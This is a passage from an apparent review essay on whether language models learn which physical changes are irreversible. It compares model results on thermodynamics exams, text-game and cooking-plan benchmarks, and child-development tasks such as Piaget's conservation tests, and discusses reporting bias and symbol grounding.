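$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_k P(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}) = \prod_k P(x_k \mid x_{k+1},\dots,x_n)$$

Sahasrabudhe concludes that training is "direction-blind" and that any sense of direction must come from the texts or from later training. But the model learns from those texts, so an equal loss in both directions doesn't stop it from learning that a change runs one way, as a small example shows.

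Suppose every text about an egg gives its state at two moments, and three histories are equally common: raw then raw, raw then cooked, and cooked then cooked. Texts about ice have four histories, also equally common, because ice can melt and water can freeze.

| Texts | What a forward model learns | What a backward model learns | Best loss, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | After "cooked" comes "cooked" | Before "raw" comes "raw" | log 3 |
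| Ice | After "liquid" comes either state | Before "solid" comes either state | log 4 |

The two egg models have the same loss and assign zero probability to an egg being cooked and then raw. Both ice models assign a probability of one in four to water being liquid and then solid. Models trained in either direction therefore learn the difference between eggs and ice, because that difference is in the texts.

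Sahasrabudhe even provides a way to measure it, called the time-reversal divergence:

$$A = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P \,\|\, P^R\right)$$

P gives the probability of each text and Pᴿ the probability of the same text in reverse. The term D_KL is the average difference between the logarithms of the two, and dividing by n gives the difference per token. This difference is zero for the ice texts, because each history is as common as its reverse, and infinite for the egg texts, because one history happens and its reverse never does. Sahasrabudhe accepts that the number is above zero for human language but argues that training does not account for it. However, A can be calculated from P alone, and training pushes a model's probabilities towards P, so a model that matched P perfectly would reproduce the asymmetry.

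The paper is a theoretical argument with no experiments, so it doesn't show that any real model fails to learn which events are irreversible. Its toy example also can't distinguish a change that nobody can undo from one that nobody bothers to undo. If writers never mention refreezing a puddle, for example, melting will look as irreversible as frying an egg.

A more direct approach is to measure how differently an actual model scores a text and its reverse. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) does this with GPT-2, reversing either the tokens or the order of the sentences. Five newer language models wrote the test texts, some about causes and effects and some not. When the researchers reversed the tokens, the difference between the two kinds of text depended strongly on which model had written them. Reversing tokens also breaks the grammar, so it is a poor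 test of whether a model represents irreversible physical changes. Reversing the order of the sentences is closer to running a film backwards, because each sentence still makes sense.

### Passing a physics exam

Textbooks discuss irreversibility at length, so a model could learn the formal theory without having to infer it from stories. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) introduced 50 multiple-choice questions on undergraduate thermodynamics because existing science benchmarks hardly covered entropy or reversibility. Each question has four options, and 17 of the 50 require reading a diagram.

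| Questions | Average of 19 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 33 in text only | 67% | DeepSeek R1, 88% |
| 17 with diagrams | 32% | o3, 76% |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest over all 50 questions, at 82%. Geißler and colleagues had set 95% as the standard for a model that tutors students without supervision.

The models did well on questions that a standard fact could answer, such as whether entropy rises when a gas expands into a vacuum. They did worse when a process ran too fast to be reversible. One question involves a gas such as helium, which a piston squeezes to half its volume within a millisecond. If the piston moved slowly and no heat escaped, the temperature would rise by a factor of

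$$\frac{T_1}{T_0} = 2^{2/3} \approx 1.59$$

Starting at 20 °C, the gas would reach about 192 °C. A sudden squeeze sends shock waves through the gas, which heat it further, so the real temperature must be higher. Letting the piston back out would not return the gas to its original state.

Many models applied the formula for slow compression to a question explicitly about a fast process. The strongest ones increasingly recognised that this formula gives only a lower limit. Geißler and colleagues report no separate score for irreversible processes, so the size of this weakness is unclear. There seem to be no published results for the strongest models of 2026.

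A good score on a physics exam would also be weak evidence that a model can judge everyday changes, because physicists have a stricter standard for reversibility. By that standard, an ice cube melting on a warm table is irreversible, even though the water can be refrozen. A model that has learned the textbook meaning could therefore answer yes to "is melting irreversible?", which is wrong in the everyday sense. It is safer to ask whether Tom can have his ice cube back by the morning.

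An exam question also lists the conditions that matter, but someone deciding whether to put a wet phone in the oven has to notice unprompted that the effects might be permanent.

### Boiling, melting and burning on command

ScienceWorld, one of the text games from the earlier tests of simulators, requires a model to make physical changes itself. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) describes the game as having a kitchen, a workshop and a greenhouse, more than 200 kinds of object, and 30 types of task from primary-school science. The model types commands, reads the results and tries again. To boil water, for example, it must find some, put it in a suitable container, heat it and wait.

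The scores suggest that these tasks are harder than finding things. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which had trained on the game:

| Task | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Find a living thing | 100 |
| Boil a substance | 68.9 |
| Change a substance's state of matter | 62.2 |
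| Measure the melting point of a known substance | 39.1 |

Each row covers only nine or ten versions of the task. The harder tasks also take many more steps. Successful attempts at boiling last 45 steps on average, compared with about 12 for successful searches for a living thing. An agent can therefore fail because it gets lost on the way to the stove.

Better planning helps with the long tasks. In *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026), a model divides each task into four smaller goals and compares its situation with the current goal before every action. This raised the share of ScienceWorld tasks that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed without further training from 25.6% to 33.6%. Plans helped when they named the necessary operations, such as heating, but could make the agent worse when they only restated the final goal.

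ScienceWorld tests whether a model can cause a change, but not whether it would be cautious about one it couldn't undo. Its scores don't separate reversible changes from permanent ones, and the boiling task counts either as success. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reproduces the task's instruction, which tells the agent to boil water but adds that burning is acceptable for substances without a boiling point. An agent that burns a piece of wood to ash and one that boils a pot of water can both succeed.

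### Plans that work and still ruin the dish

*SIMMER* comes closest to testing that. Its simulated kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, which combine into about 46,800 plausible interactions. The researchers collected recipes from wikiHow and Instructables, used GPT-5.4 to extract the actions and objects, and corrected the results by hand. An egg, for example, starts raw, whole, dirty and in the fridge.

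A model receives a cooking task, a list of the objects, and the preconditions and effects of every action. It then writes the complete plan, and a program carries out the plan step by step. The program looks for two main kinds of failure:

- An immediate failure breaks a precondition, as when a plan chops a lettuce before anyone has picked up the knife. The program detects it at that step.
- A latent failure breaks no precondition, so nothing seems wrong until later. The program looks for these after the last step.

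Some latent failures are irreversible. A cook who forgets to salt a soup can add the salt at the table, but one who forgets the baking powder in a cake can add it only before baking.

One of GPT-5.4's plans shows how a dish can go wrong without any error along the way. It uses bacon, egg, bread and parmesan.

| Step | What the cook does | What has changed without any error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Picks up the raw bacon | The cook's hands carry bacteria |
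| 16 | Puts the bacon in the pan, then cooks it and the egg | The bacon becomes safe, but the hands do not |
| 46 | Picks up the bread | The bread carries bacteria |
| 53 | Puts on the parmesan | The cheese does too |
| End | Serves the dish | The stove is still on |

Every action was possible when the cook took it. Washing hands before step 46 would have prevented the problem. Once the dish is on the table, someone can still switch off the stove, but can't make the meal safe as served. In a better plan, GPT-5.4 handled the bread and parmesan first, picked up the bacon only at step 27, and turned off the stove before serving.

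Whether the researchers' label "irreversible" fits depends on the dish. In another of their examples, a cook slices raw chicken and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. They write that nothing can undo the contamination, but their program doesn't count contaminated food as a failure if the cook heats it afterwards. The cook could still use the vegetables in a soup, but not in a raw salad.

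### Six models and two remedies

The researchers gave six models 100 tasks in March 2026. They also tried two remedies. In Self-Refine, the model writes a plan, reviews it against a checklist and corrects it. In "counterfactual foresight", it predicts the effects of each step, checks them for problems and revises the step before moving on. The table shows the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each kind.

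| Model | Any | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Irreversible, Self-Refine | Irreversible, foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 | 39 | 37 |

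Even the best model produced a flawless plan only 17% of the time, mostly because of immediate failures. The simulated cook can hold only one object, and plans often had it reach for an egg while still holding a bowl. These mistakes are easy to fix and have little to do with whether a change can be undone.

GPT-5.4 had latent failures in almost twice as many plans as Claude Opus 4.6, but about half of those failures were reversible. Nearly all of Claude's were irreversible, so Claude had slightly more plans with permanent damage.

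The most common cause was contamination spread by contact. Some models also skipped steps that recipes leave unsaid, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it. A third cause was failing to tidy up after the food was ready, for example by leaving the oven on. The plans went wrong because the models overlooked a change or overlooked that it mattered. These errors do not show that any model thought a fried egg could become raw again.

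Foresight reduced the average number of irreversible failures per plan for all six models, from 1.03 to 0.26 for Claude. The share of plans with at least one such failure barely changed for the weaker models. It rose slightly for Gemini and Qwen, though differences of one to three plans in a hundred could be due to chance.

There are two reasons to be careful about the large improvements. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort in the baseline and at high effort with foresight, and Claude was also allowed to reason for longer with foresight, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Also, the baseline instructions didn't mention food safety, while the foresight instructions named the hazards that the program checks for, including unwashed hands, shared cutting boards and undercooked eggs. With the foresight instructions, a model no longer had to notice by itself that raw meat was a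 problem.

Further tests on GPT-5.4 separate these effects a little. The figures are average failures per plan.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline instructions | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Examples of latent failures | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Instructions to track states | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Instructions to check for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
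| Full foresight instructions | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Feedback after every step (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 |

Careful state tracking removed most of the immediate failures but hardly affected the permanent ones. Checking for hazards did the opposite. A model can evidently track the state accurately and still fail to check whether the next step will make the goal unreachable. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' models could get better at predicting the next state without getting much better at judging which states they could still reach.

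The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants such a model to control a robot. With ReAct, the model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next, so it can correct a blocked step at once. This almost eliminated immediate failures but increased irreversible ones. The model gets no warning when contaminated hands touch bread, and the extra actions it took to recover from blocked steps gave it more chances to spread the contamination.

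## Language models and children on the same kinds of task

Comparing language models with adults shows how far the models fall short, but not whether they make mistakes like those of children still learning how objects behave. For example, GPT-5.4's simulated cook carried bacteria from raw bacon to the bread, as a five-year-old might. Comparing models with children could show whether their mistakes are similar, if both were given the same problem. However, some researchers have given models a children's test and compared the results with adults, and others have tested children under easier conditions than the models. Published comparisons mostly concern what an action does to an object and what stays the same afterwards, and none seems to test both models and children on whether a change can be undone.

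### Coins, straws, water and playdough

Piaget's conservation tasks are an obvious starting point because psychologists know roughly when children pass them. Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less*, turned these tasks into sequences of three pictures. One sequence shows a tall glass of coloured water, a hand pouring the water, and the water in a shorter glass. GPT-4o answered 97% of the sequences correctly, but nobody in the pictures added or removed anything, so "the same" was always the right answer.

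*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, introduces ConservationBench, a benchmark that adds the missing controls. The team filmed 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same and 192 matching ones in which it changes.

| Objects | Quantity stays the same | Quantity changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two rows of coins | Someone spreads out one row | Someone spreads out one row and adds a coin to it |
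| Two straws | Someone moves one | Someone moves one and alters its length |
| Coloured water | Someone pours all of it into a glass of another shape | Someone leaves much of it in the first glass |
| Playdough | Someone reshapes the whole lump | Someone keeps part of it in their hand |

Luo and colleagues tested 112 vision-language models, the strongest of them from 2025. The models saw between 3 and 16 frames from each video and chose one of three answers: the two amounts are the same, one is greater, or the other is greater. Average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Six adults who answered a sample of the questions scored 98.35%.

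| Who answered | Quantity stays the same | Quantity changes | Average | Both videos of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six adults | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 63.7% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 60.4% | 37.2% |
| InternVL 3.5, 1B | 96.4% | 2.5% | 49.4% | 1.6% |
| Mantis 8B | 12.3% | 43.8% | 28.1% | 1.5% |
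| Always "the same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

The InternVL model with one billion parameters did better than Gemini on the first set but failed almost completely on the second. It evidently answered "the same" nearly every time. Across all 112 models, those that did better on one set tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.51), as expected if the models differed largely in how often they answered "the same". A program that always gave that answer would average 50% across the two sets, and only 19 models did better than that.

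Of the 112 models tested, 82 got both videos of a pair right less than 10% of the time. Luo and colleagues report that only three models beat chance on this measure, but they use 33.3% as chance, which is the level for a single question. Guessing gets both right one time in nine, or about 11%, and 27 models scored above that. The best models can therefore tell some of the pairs apart, so the paper's title is too sweeping to describe them.

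### Why "the same" comes so easily

Luo and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by replacing every frame with a blank white image. The 62 models they tested this way still answered "the same" 72% to 86% of the time, depending on which answer was correct for the original video. With the real videos in which nothing had changed, they gave that answer only about 60% of the time. The real frames therefore made the models less likely to answer correctly when nothing had changed.

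The wording of the question alone seems to trigger the answer. A likely reason is that questions about whether two glasses hold the same amount appear in training text mostly in accounts of Piaget's work, where the answer is always yes. The 2024 results fit this explanation. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time when given the whole sequence, but only 31% when given just a final picture of two rows or two straws, which looks less like a famous experiment.

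Giving the models extra frames did not reliably improve their scores, and asking them to describe the images before answering lowered their scores on the coin and straw tasks. Another prompt began by defining conservation as the understanding that quantities remain unchanged when appearances change. With this prompt, 12 models recognized that the number of coins had changed only 1% of the time. This is a poor test of whether an explanation helps, because the definition strongly suggests the wrong answer, that the number stayed the same.

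Luo and colleagues also examined the internal workings of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When it wrongly answered "the same", it was more confident than when it correctly identified a change, and it gave more weight to the first frame. This resembles GPT-3's tendency to repeat the boxes' starting contents, although the Qwen evidence comes from a single small model.

No child has taken ConservationBench. Its human baseline comes from adults, so it shows that the questions have clear answers but can't be used to match a model's score to an age. Children would probably make different mistakes from models. A typical four-year-old says that the longer row has more coins, which is true in the control videos because the extra coin goes into the row that someone spreads out. Such a child would get the coin controls right and the ordinary coin videos wrong. Most models do the reverse, but the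 child's average score would be similar to theirs.

Of the five abilities, these videos test survival, meaning what stays the same through a change. All the ordinary changes are easy to undo.

### Changes that three-year-olds can copy

In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) tested 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four models on a task based on research such as the experiments with the wizard Gwen. Each item shows an everyday object before and after a change in its colour, size, number or orientation. The person or model identifies the kind of change, then exactly how the object changed, and finally picks the picture in which a new object has changed in the same way.

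The models could usually name the kind of change, and some did this better than the children on colour and rotation. They did worse at describing the change exactly and worst at applying it to another object, whereas the children could do both. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the four models, still did worse than the children on number and mirror images. Where the models did poorly, they still did poorly when told the correct rule.

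The comparison is close to fair, because both groups saw the same pictures and chose from the same options. The remaining differences mostly favoured the children. Psychologists reworded the first two questions for them, although the same rewording didn't help the models. The children also had a practice item with feedback, and the researchers excluded any child who failed it three times but kept weak models in the results.

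Newer models may do better. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports scores on 700 of these items for two models that Yiu and colleagues did not test. GPT-4o, from 2024, chose the right picture for the new object 55% of the time, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 87% of the time. Gemini got all three steps right on 76% of the items. The items are public, so both models may have been trained on them.

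Yiu and colleagues also included items in which nothing changed, and two of the older models, LLaVA-1.5 and Mantis, reported a change in every one. Several versions of Mantis also tended to report a change on ConservationBench, so not every model defaults to answering "the same".

KiVA's changes are all reversible, such as objects growing or shrinking and items appearing or disappearing. A child or model that does well can recognise and repeat a change, which is part of the table's "result" row, but may not know whether the change would last.

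### Small models with a child's share of words

Another way to even out the comparison is to limit what the model has read. *BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) tests two baby language models, trained on 10 million and 100 million words that included speech to children. The benchmark turns 19 classic experiments from developmental psychology into multiple-choice questions. One task is based on Goswami and Brown's analogies, such as the melting chocolate and the melting snowman. In another, the model must judge whether an effect can happen without a cause, or before it.

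GPT-5.2 wrote a question and ten variants of it for each task, and Dhole checked and edited them. Each model's answer was the option with the highest log probability.

| Task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal analogy | 6 of 11 (55%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Physical cause and effect | 7 of 11 (64%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| What would have happened otherwise | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
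| Conservation of number | 11 of 11 (100%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Working out which thing causes which | 9 of 11 (82%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| All 19 tasks | 109 of 209 (52%) | 112 of 209 (54%) |

The first three rows suggest that training on more text helps a model learn about causes, but eleven questions are too few for a firm conclusion. On analogy, the two models' scores differ by two questions, and the 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 43% to 90% for 8 out of 11 and from about 28% to 79% for 6 out of 11.

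The perfect score on physical cause and effect looks more convincing. However, the larger model got everything right and the smaller one missed four, so they differ on exactly four questions, all in favour of the larger. If each of those differences were a coin toss, all four would fall the same way with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

Among 19 tasks, a result like that should sometimes occur by chance. The eleven questions are also variations on one idea, so a model that happens to be biased toward one phrase could get them all right.

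The last three rows of the table are evidence against the simple explanation that models do better when they learn from more text. The largest difference between the two models on the benchmark favours the smaller one, and their total scores over all 209 questions differ by only three answers. The smaller model's perfect score on conservation may not show understanding, and neither may GPT-4o's 97%, because "the same" may be the right answer to every conservation question.

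No children answered these questions either. Dhole compares the tasks with published findings about children, who mostly saw pictures, puppets or real objects, and notes that most of the tasks are trivial for frontier models once put into text. A perfect score from a large model would be weak evidence of physical understanding, because the experiments are well known and the text already describes everything a child would have to see. The benchmark is more useful for tracking small models as they learn, though it would need many more questions per task.

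### Matching the mistakes as well as the score

The largest set of data from children comes from LEVANTE, an international project that measures how children learn. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Its six tasks cover mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, other people's beliefs, visual patterns and mentally rotating a shape. None involves a physical change, but a test of physical changes could adopt the study's methods.

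The children didn't all see the same questions, because the test adapted to each child to avoid boredom and frustration. Tan and colleagues therefore estimated an ability θ for every child and a difficulty δ for every question, using a model of the form

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

A child whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right, before adjusting for guessing. The researchers could then estimate how the children would have done on all the questions the models answered.

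Tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for larger models too, although the agreement was weaker than between two groups of children. The models did relatively well on vocabulary and scored around chance on mental rotation. Within a task, the agreement was weaker still. In mathematics, for example, children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions, and the models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture.

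Tan and colleagues then compared the wrong answers. For each question they measured how far a model's spread of answers, m, lay from the children's, d:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, m) = \sum_i d_i \ln \frac{d_i}{m_i}$$

A result of zero means that the two spreads are identical. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added a tiny amount, 10⁻¹², to each share. An invented question with four pictures shows what this measures:

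| | Right picture | Wrong picture A | Wrong picture B | Wrong picture C | Distance from children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 60% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0.45 |
| Model 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.1 |

Models 1 and 2 are equally accurate, but when they err, only Model 1 tends to choose the same wrong picture as children. Model 3 makes no errors, so it scores as extremely unlike a child.

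In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs, the smallest models answered most like less able children, who were often younger, and larger models answered most like more able children. Part of this pattern follows from accuracy alone, since a very accurate model cannot resemble children who are often wrong, but it might also mean that small models make childlike mistakes.

The measure is also sensitive to how many times the researchers run each model, which was at least ten per question. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs. If 5% of children choose that answer, its absence alone adds about 1.2 to the distance. More runs, or a larger constant in place of 10⁻¹², would make small differences easier to trust.

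How a model compares with children can also depend on the prompt. In preliminary tests, the smallest Qwen model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84% across prompts. A researcher could rank it well below another model or above it by changing the prompt.

### Steering through an arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) also tried to compare children and models on actions in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*. They used Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which a player moves a ball-shaped body to collect green and yellow spheres. Its tasks come from laboratory studies of animals. Some require a detour around a wall, some hide the reward, and the hardest require using an object as a tool. Touching a red zone ends the attempt, so that mistake can't be undone.

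Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 40 tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had completed in an earlier study. The children did better at every level of difficulty. The models managed some of the simplest tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

The arena and the tasks were identical, but the conditions were not:

| | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Continuous, step by step | Short written scripts of moves and turns |
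| What they saw | The view as they moved | One picture after each script |
| Limit | The task's time limit | The time limit and at most 30 scripts |
| Practice | Could learn over all 40 tasks | Started each task afresh |

A model that turned around could miss a reward it had passed on the way. Models often narrowly missed the sphere and could then need extra turns to get back to it. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been a bigger obstacle than reasoning on some tasks. If a model can't reach the tool, the task doesn't test whether it knows what the tool does.

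The models were shown a worked example to make up for not having seen the two-minute introductory video that the children watched. The example made little overall difference on the first three levels, although GPT-4o's score on the third rose to the lower end of the children's range. These results date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models, many of which have been trained to act over long series of steps.

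### A teapot for a compass

Studies of improvised tools avoid the steering problem because the child or model only has to choose an object. In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik asked whether a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove should be used to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is associated with the compass, but only the teapot can be used to draw the circle. According to *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025), adults chose the useful object 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. When asked which object goes best with the usual tool, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

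The original team suggested that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of invention. Gjerde and colleagues point out that the gap between children and adults was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and children, but that nobody concluded from this that children can't improvise.

The researchers wrote 20 new questions and added a second tempting wrong answer to each. *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, their conference paper on the first experiment, reports that 100 adults scored 85.8%. GPT-4o scored 85.0% when it had to assess each object before choosing, and about 73% when it had to answer immediately.

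The models' explanations show what had improved since GPT-3.5. In one question, the task is to carry water without a glass, and the best option is a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose the cap only 10% of the time. Its explanation described the cap as waterproof but gave the cap's purpose, keeping water out, as a reason against using it. GPT-4o chose the cap every time, and its explanation was that the cap can be turned over and filled.

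A model from 2024 matched adults on a task that had looked like a weakness of language models a year earlier. No children answered the new questions, so it is unknown whether the model also matched them. The adults' scores in the two studies differ by ten points, which suggests that the new set is harder, so the children's 85.2% can't be compared with the model's score. The task also tests only the preconditions of an action, meaning whether an object has the properties that a job requires, and not what state the cap is in afterwards.

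### What the child has to do that the model does not

Turning a physical task into text can remove the hardest part of it. A child watching someone pour water has to notice whether any stays in the first glass. If a researcher writes that down, the model no longer has to notice it, and if the researcher leaves it out, the model can't answer. Luo and colleagues gave 12 models written descriptions of the ConservationBench videos, with or without the frames. On the water and playdough videos, the usual bias reversed. The models were right only 1% to 4% of the time when the amount had stayed the same, and 68% to 80% of the time when it had changed. The team concludes that the models' reasoning is at fault as well as their vision. But another model wrote the descriptions under instructions not to give away the answers, so some may have omitted details the models needed.

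Words can also help children. When Yiu and colleagues dropped the two spoken questions from the harder KiVA items, a new group of children chose the right picture less often than the earlier group. Purely verbal tests can overestimate models, but this result suggests that removing all the words may make a test underestimate children.

Children and models also learn from very different experience. Even the larger of Dhole's models was trained on only 100 million words, while Olmo 3 was pretrained on trillions of tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. Tan and colleagues stress that models receive far less of every kind of information except language. A four-year-old has poured water many times but has never read about Piaget. Equal scores on Piaget's tasks would not mean that children and models had learned the same thing, or had learned it equally well from the experience available to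 them.

Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that models also differ from children in the order of learning, because they can acquire difficult abilities without the simple ones that children build them on. Their example is GPT-4o, which came close to adults at understanding intentions but failed at seeing a scene from another person's viewpoint. They date the first ability to age six or seven, while some three-year-olds already have the second. The evidence from LEVANTE is more mixed, since the tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for the larger models too.

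Language models and children can make opposite errors on the same task. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o scored 22% when shown two equal rows of objects. Whenever it was wrong, it picked the shorter, more tightly packed row, whereas young children tend to pick the longer one. A teacher who knew only the score might give both the same lesson about length, which would address only the child's mistake.

A child and a model could get the same score while making different mistakes. For example, an experimenter might ask which of four changes someone could undo: melting an ice cube in its tray, dissolving salt in water, breaking a cookie and boiling an egg. A child who thinks the salt is gone for good and a model that classifies melting as irreversible would each score three out of four if their other answers were correct.

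## What the gaps say about learning the world from text

A low test score does not show that learning which physical changes can be reversed requires physical experience as well as text. A model that classifies melting as irreversible may know that water can be refrozen and have failed for some other reason. Even if it lacked that knowledge, more text, or more explicit text, might have supplied it.

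### What writers leave out

Recipes rarely mention that an egg is no longer raw, because any cook can see it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for mismatches between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

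They also compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of times people wrote about crashes. The last column divides one number by the other.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other countries and years, so the ratios are rough. Still, a program that treated these frequencies as real-world frequencies would estimate that planes crash more often than motorcycles.

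Gordon and Van Durme argue that these gaps exist because people write to inform one another, so they skip whatever they expect the reader to know. People don't usually write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", but they do mention that a crash wrecked their car, because the crash might only have dented it. Some facts hardly ever appear in writing, such as that solid objects tend to keep their shape and colour, or that someone who dies is dead afterwards.

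Writers are especially unlikely to mention that a change is permanent. A fried egg always stays fried, so they have almost no reason to say so, but somebody may complain if a mended chair breaks again.

People who depend on language for their information can be misled in the same way. Kauf and colleagues point out that blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals match the poor information about colour in what sighted people say. Blind people are able to learn, so the problem is in the language.

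### A dictionary with no pictures

Writing down the missing facts could correct reporting bias. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, made a more radical argument, which applies however much people write. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language could not learn Chinese this way.

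Harnad's proposed solution was to tie basic words to the senses through learned features, such as those that distinguish a horse from a mule. Other words could then get their meaning from combinations of the basic ones. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) therefore examines how many words a reader must know from outside the dictionary before definitions can supply the rest. On this view, a learner with some grounded words might be able to learn what frying does without having fried an egg.

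*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed this argument only at symbolic AI (programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules) and thought neural networks could be part of the answer. Language models are neural networks, but a text-only model can connect its words only to other words. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) therefore repeats the objection for text. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) still denies that ChatGPT understands, because it has no direct contact with the things its words refer to, but he admits that nobody understands how it does so well without that contact.

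Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what somebody intends to communicate. By that definition, a model could correctly predict what happens to every egg and still not have learned any meaning, so its accuracy on questions about eggs neither supports nor refutes their conclusion.

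Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, make claims that are easier to test. They describe five "world scopes" that a learner might have: small collections of text, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. A learner with only the internet might find out that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how easily each one squashes. Adding video would help with that. They expected that even a model with video would probably fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it has never thrown anything. (The question has now been in print since 2020, so a correct answer today would be weak evidence against them.)

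The frisbee argument also applies to irreversible changes. Bisk and colleagues note that people first learn the effects of actions by trial and error, for instance by stacking blocks. A toddler who tries to push a broken cookie back together learns that it won't rejoin, which watching it break would not have shown.

### Passing on what others found out

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), the study with the teapot and the compass, also emphasises action. It describes language models as "cultural technologies", like writing and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. Finding something out is a different process, in which a learner predicts what will happen, acts, and revises its beliefs if the prediction was wrong. The paper argues that nothing in a typical language model's training checks the text against the world in this way.

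Yiu and colleagues also explain how test scores could help settle the matter. If a model trained only on language can do something, people can pass that ability on through language, but if it can't, the ability may require contact with the world. The second inference is weaker because models can fail for many reasons, and they are careful to write "may".

Their own results show how quickly a failure can shrink. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, chose the useful object in only 9% of cases, far less often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also had no experience of handling objects.

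Yiu and colleagues' description also fits newer models less well. They contrast language models with systems that learn by reinforcement, which act and then adjust to the result. Language models now get some training by reward too, so a model can learn from whether its program ran, but it gets no such feedback about physical changes to things like eggs.

In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models can work out the rules of a hidden automaton by asking questions. An automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a string of symbols, then accepts or rejects the string. The model could ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, or propose a complete set of rules and ask whether it was right. Reasoning models did much better than others, but performance fell sharply as the automata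 got larger, and all the models were less reliable and less efficient than classic algorithms for the task.

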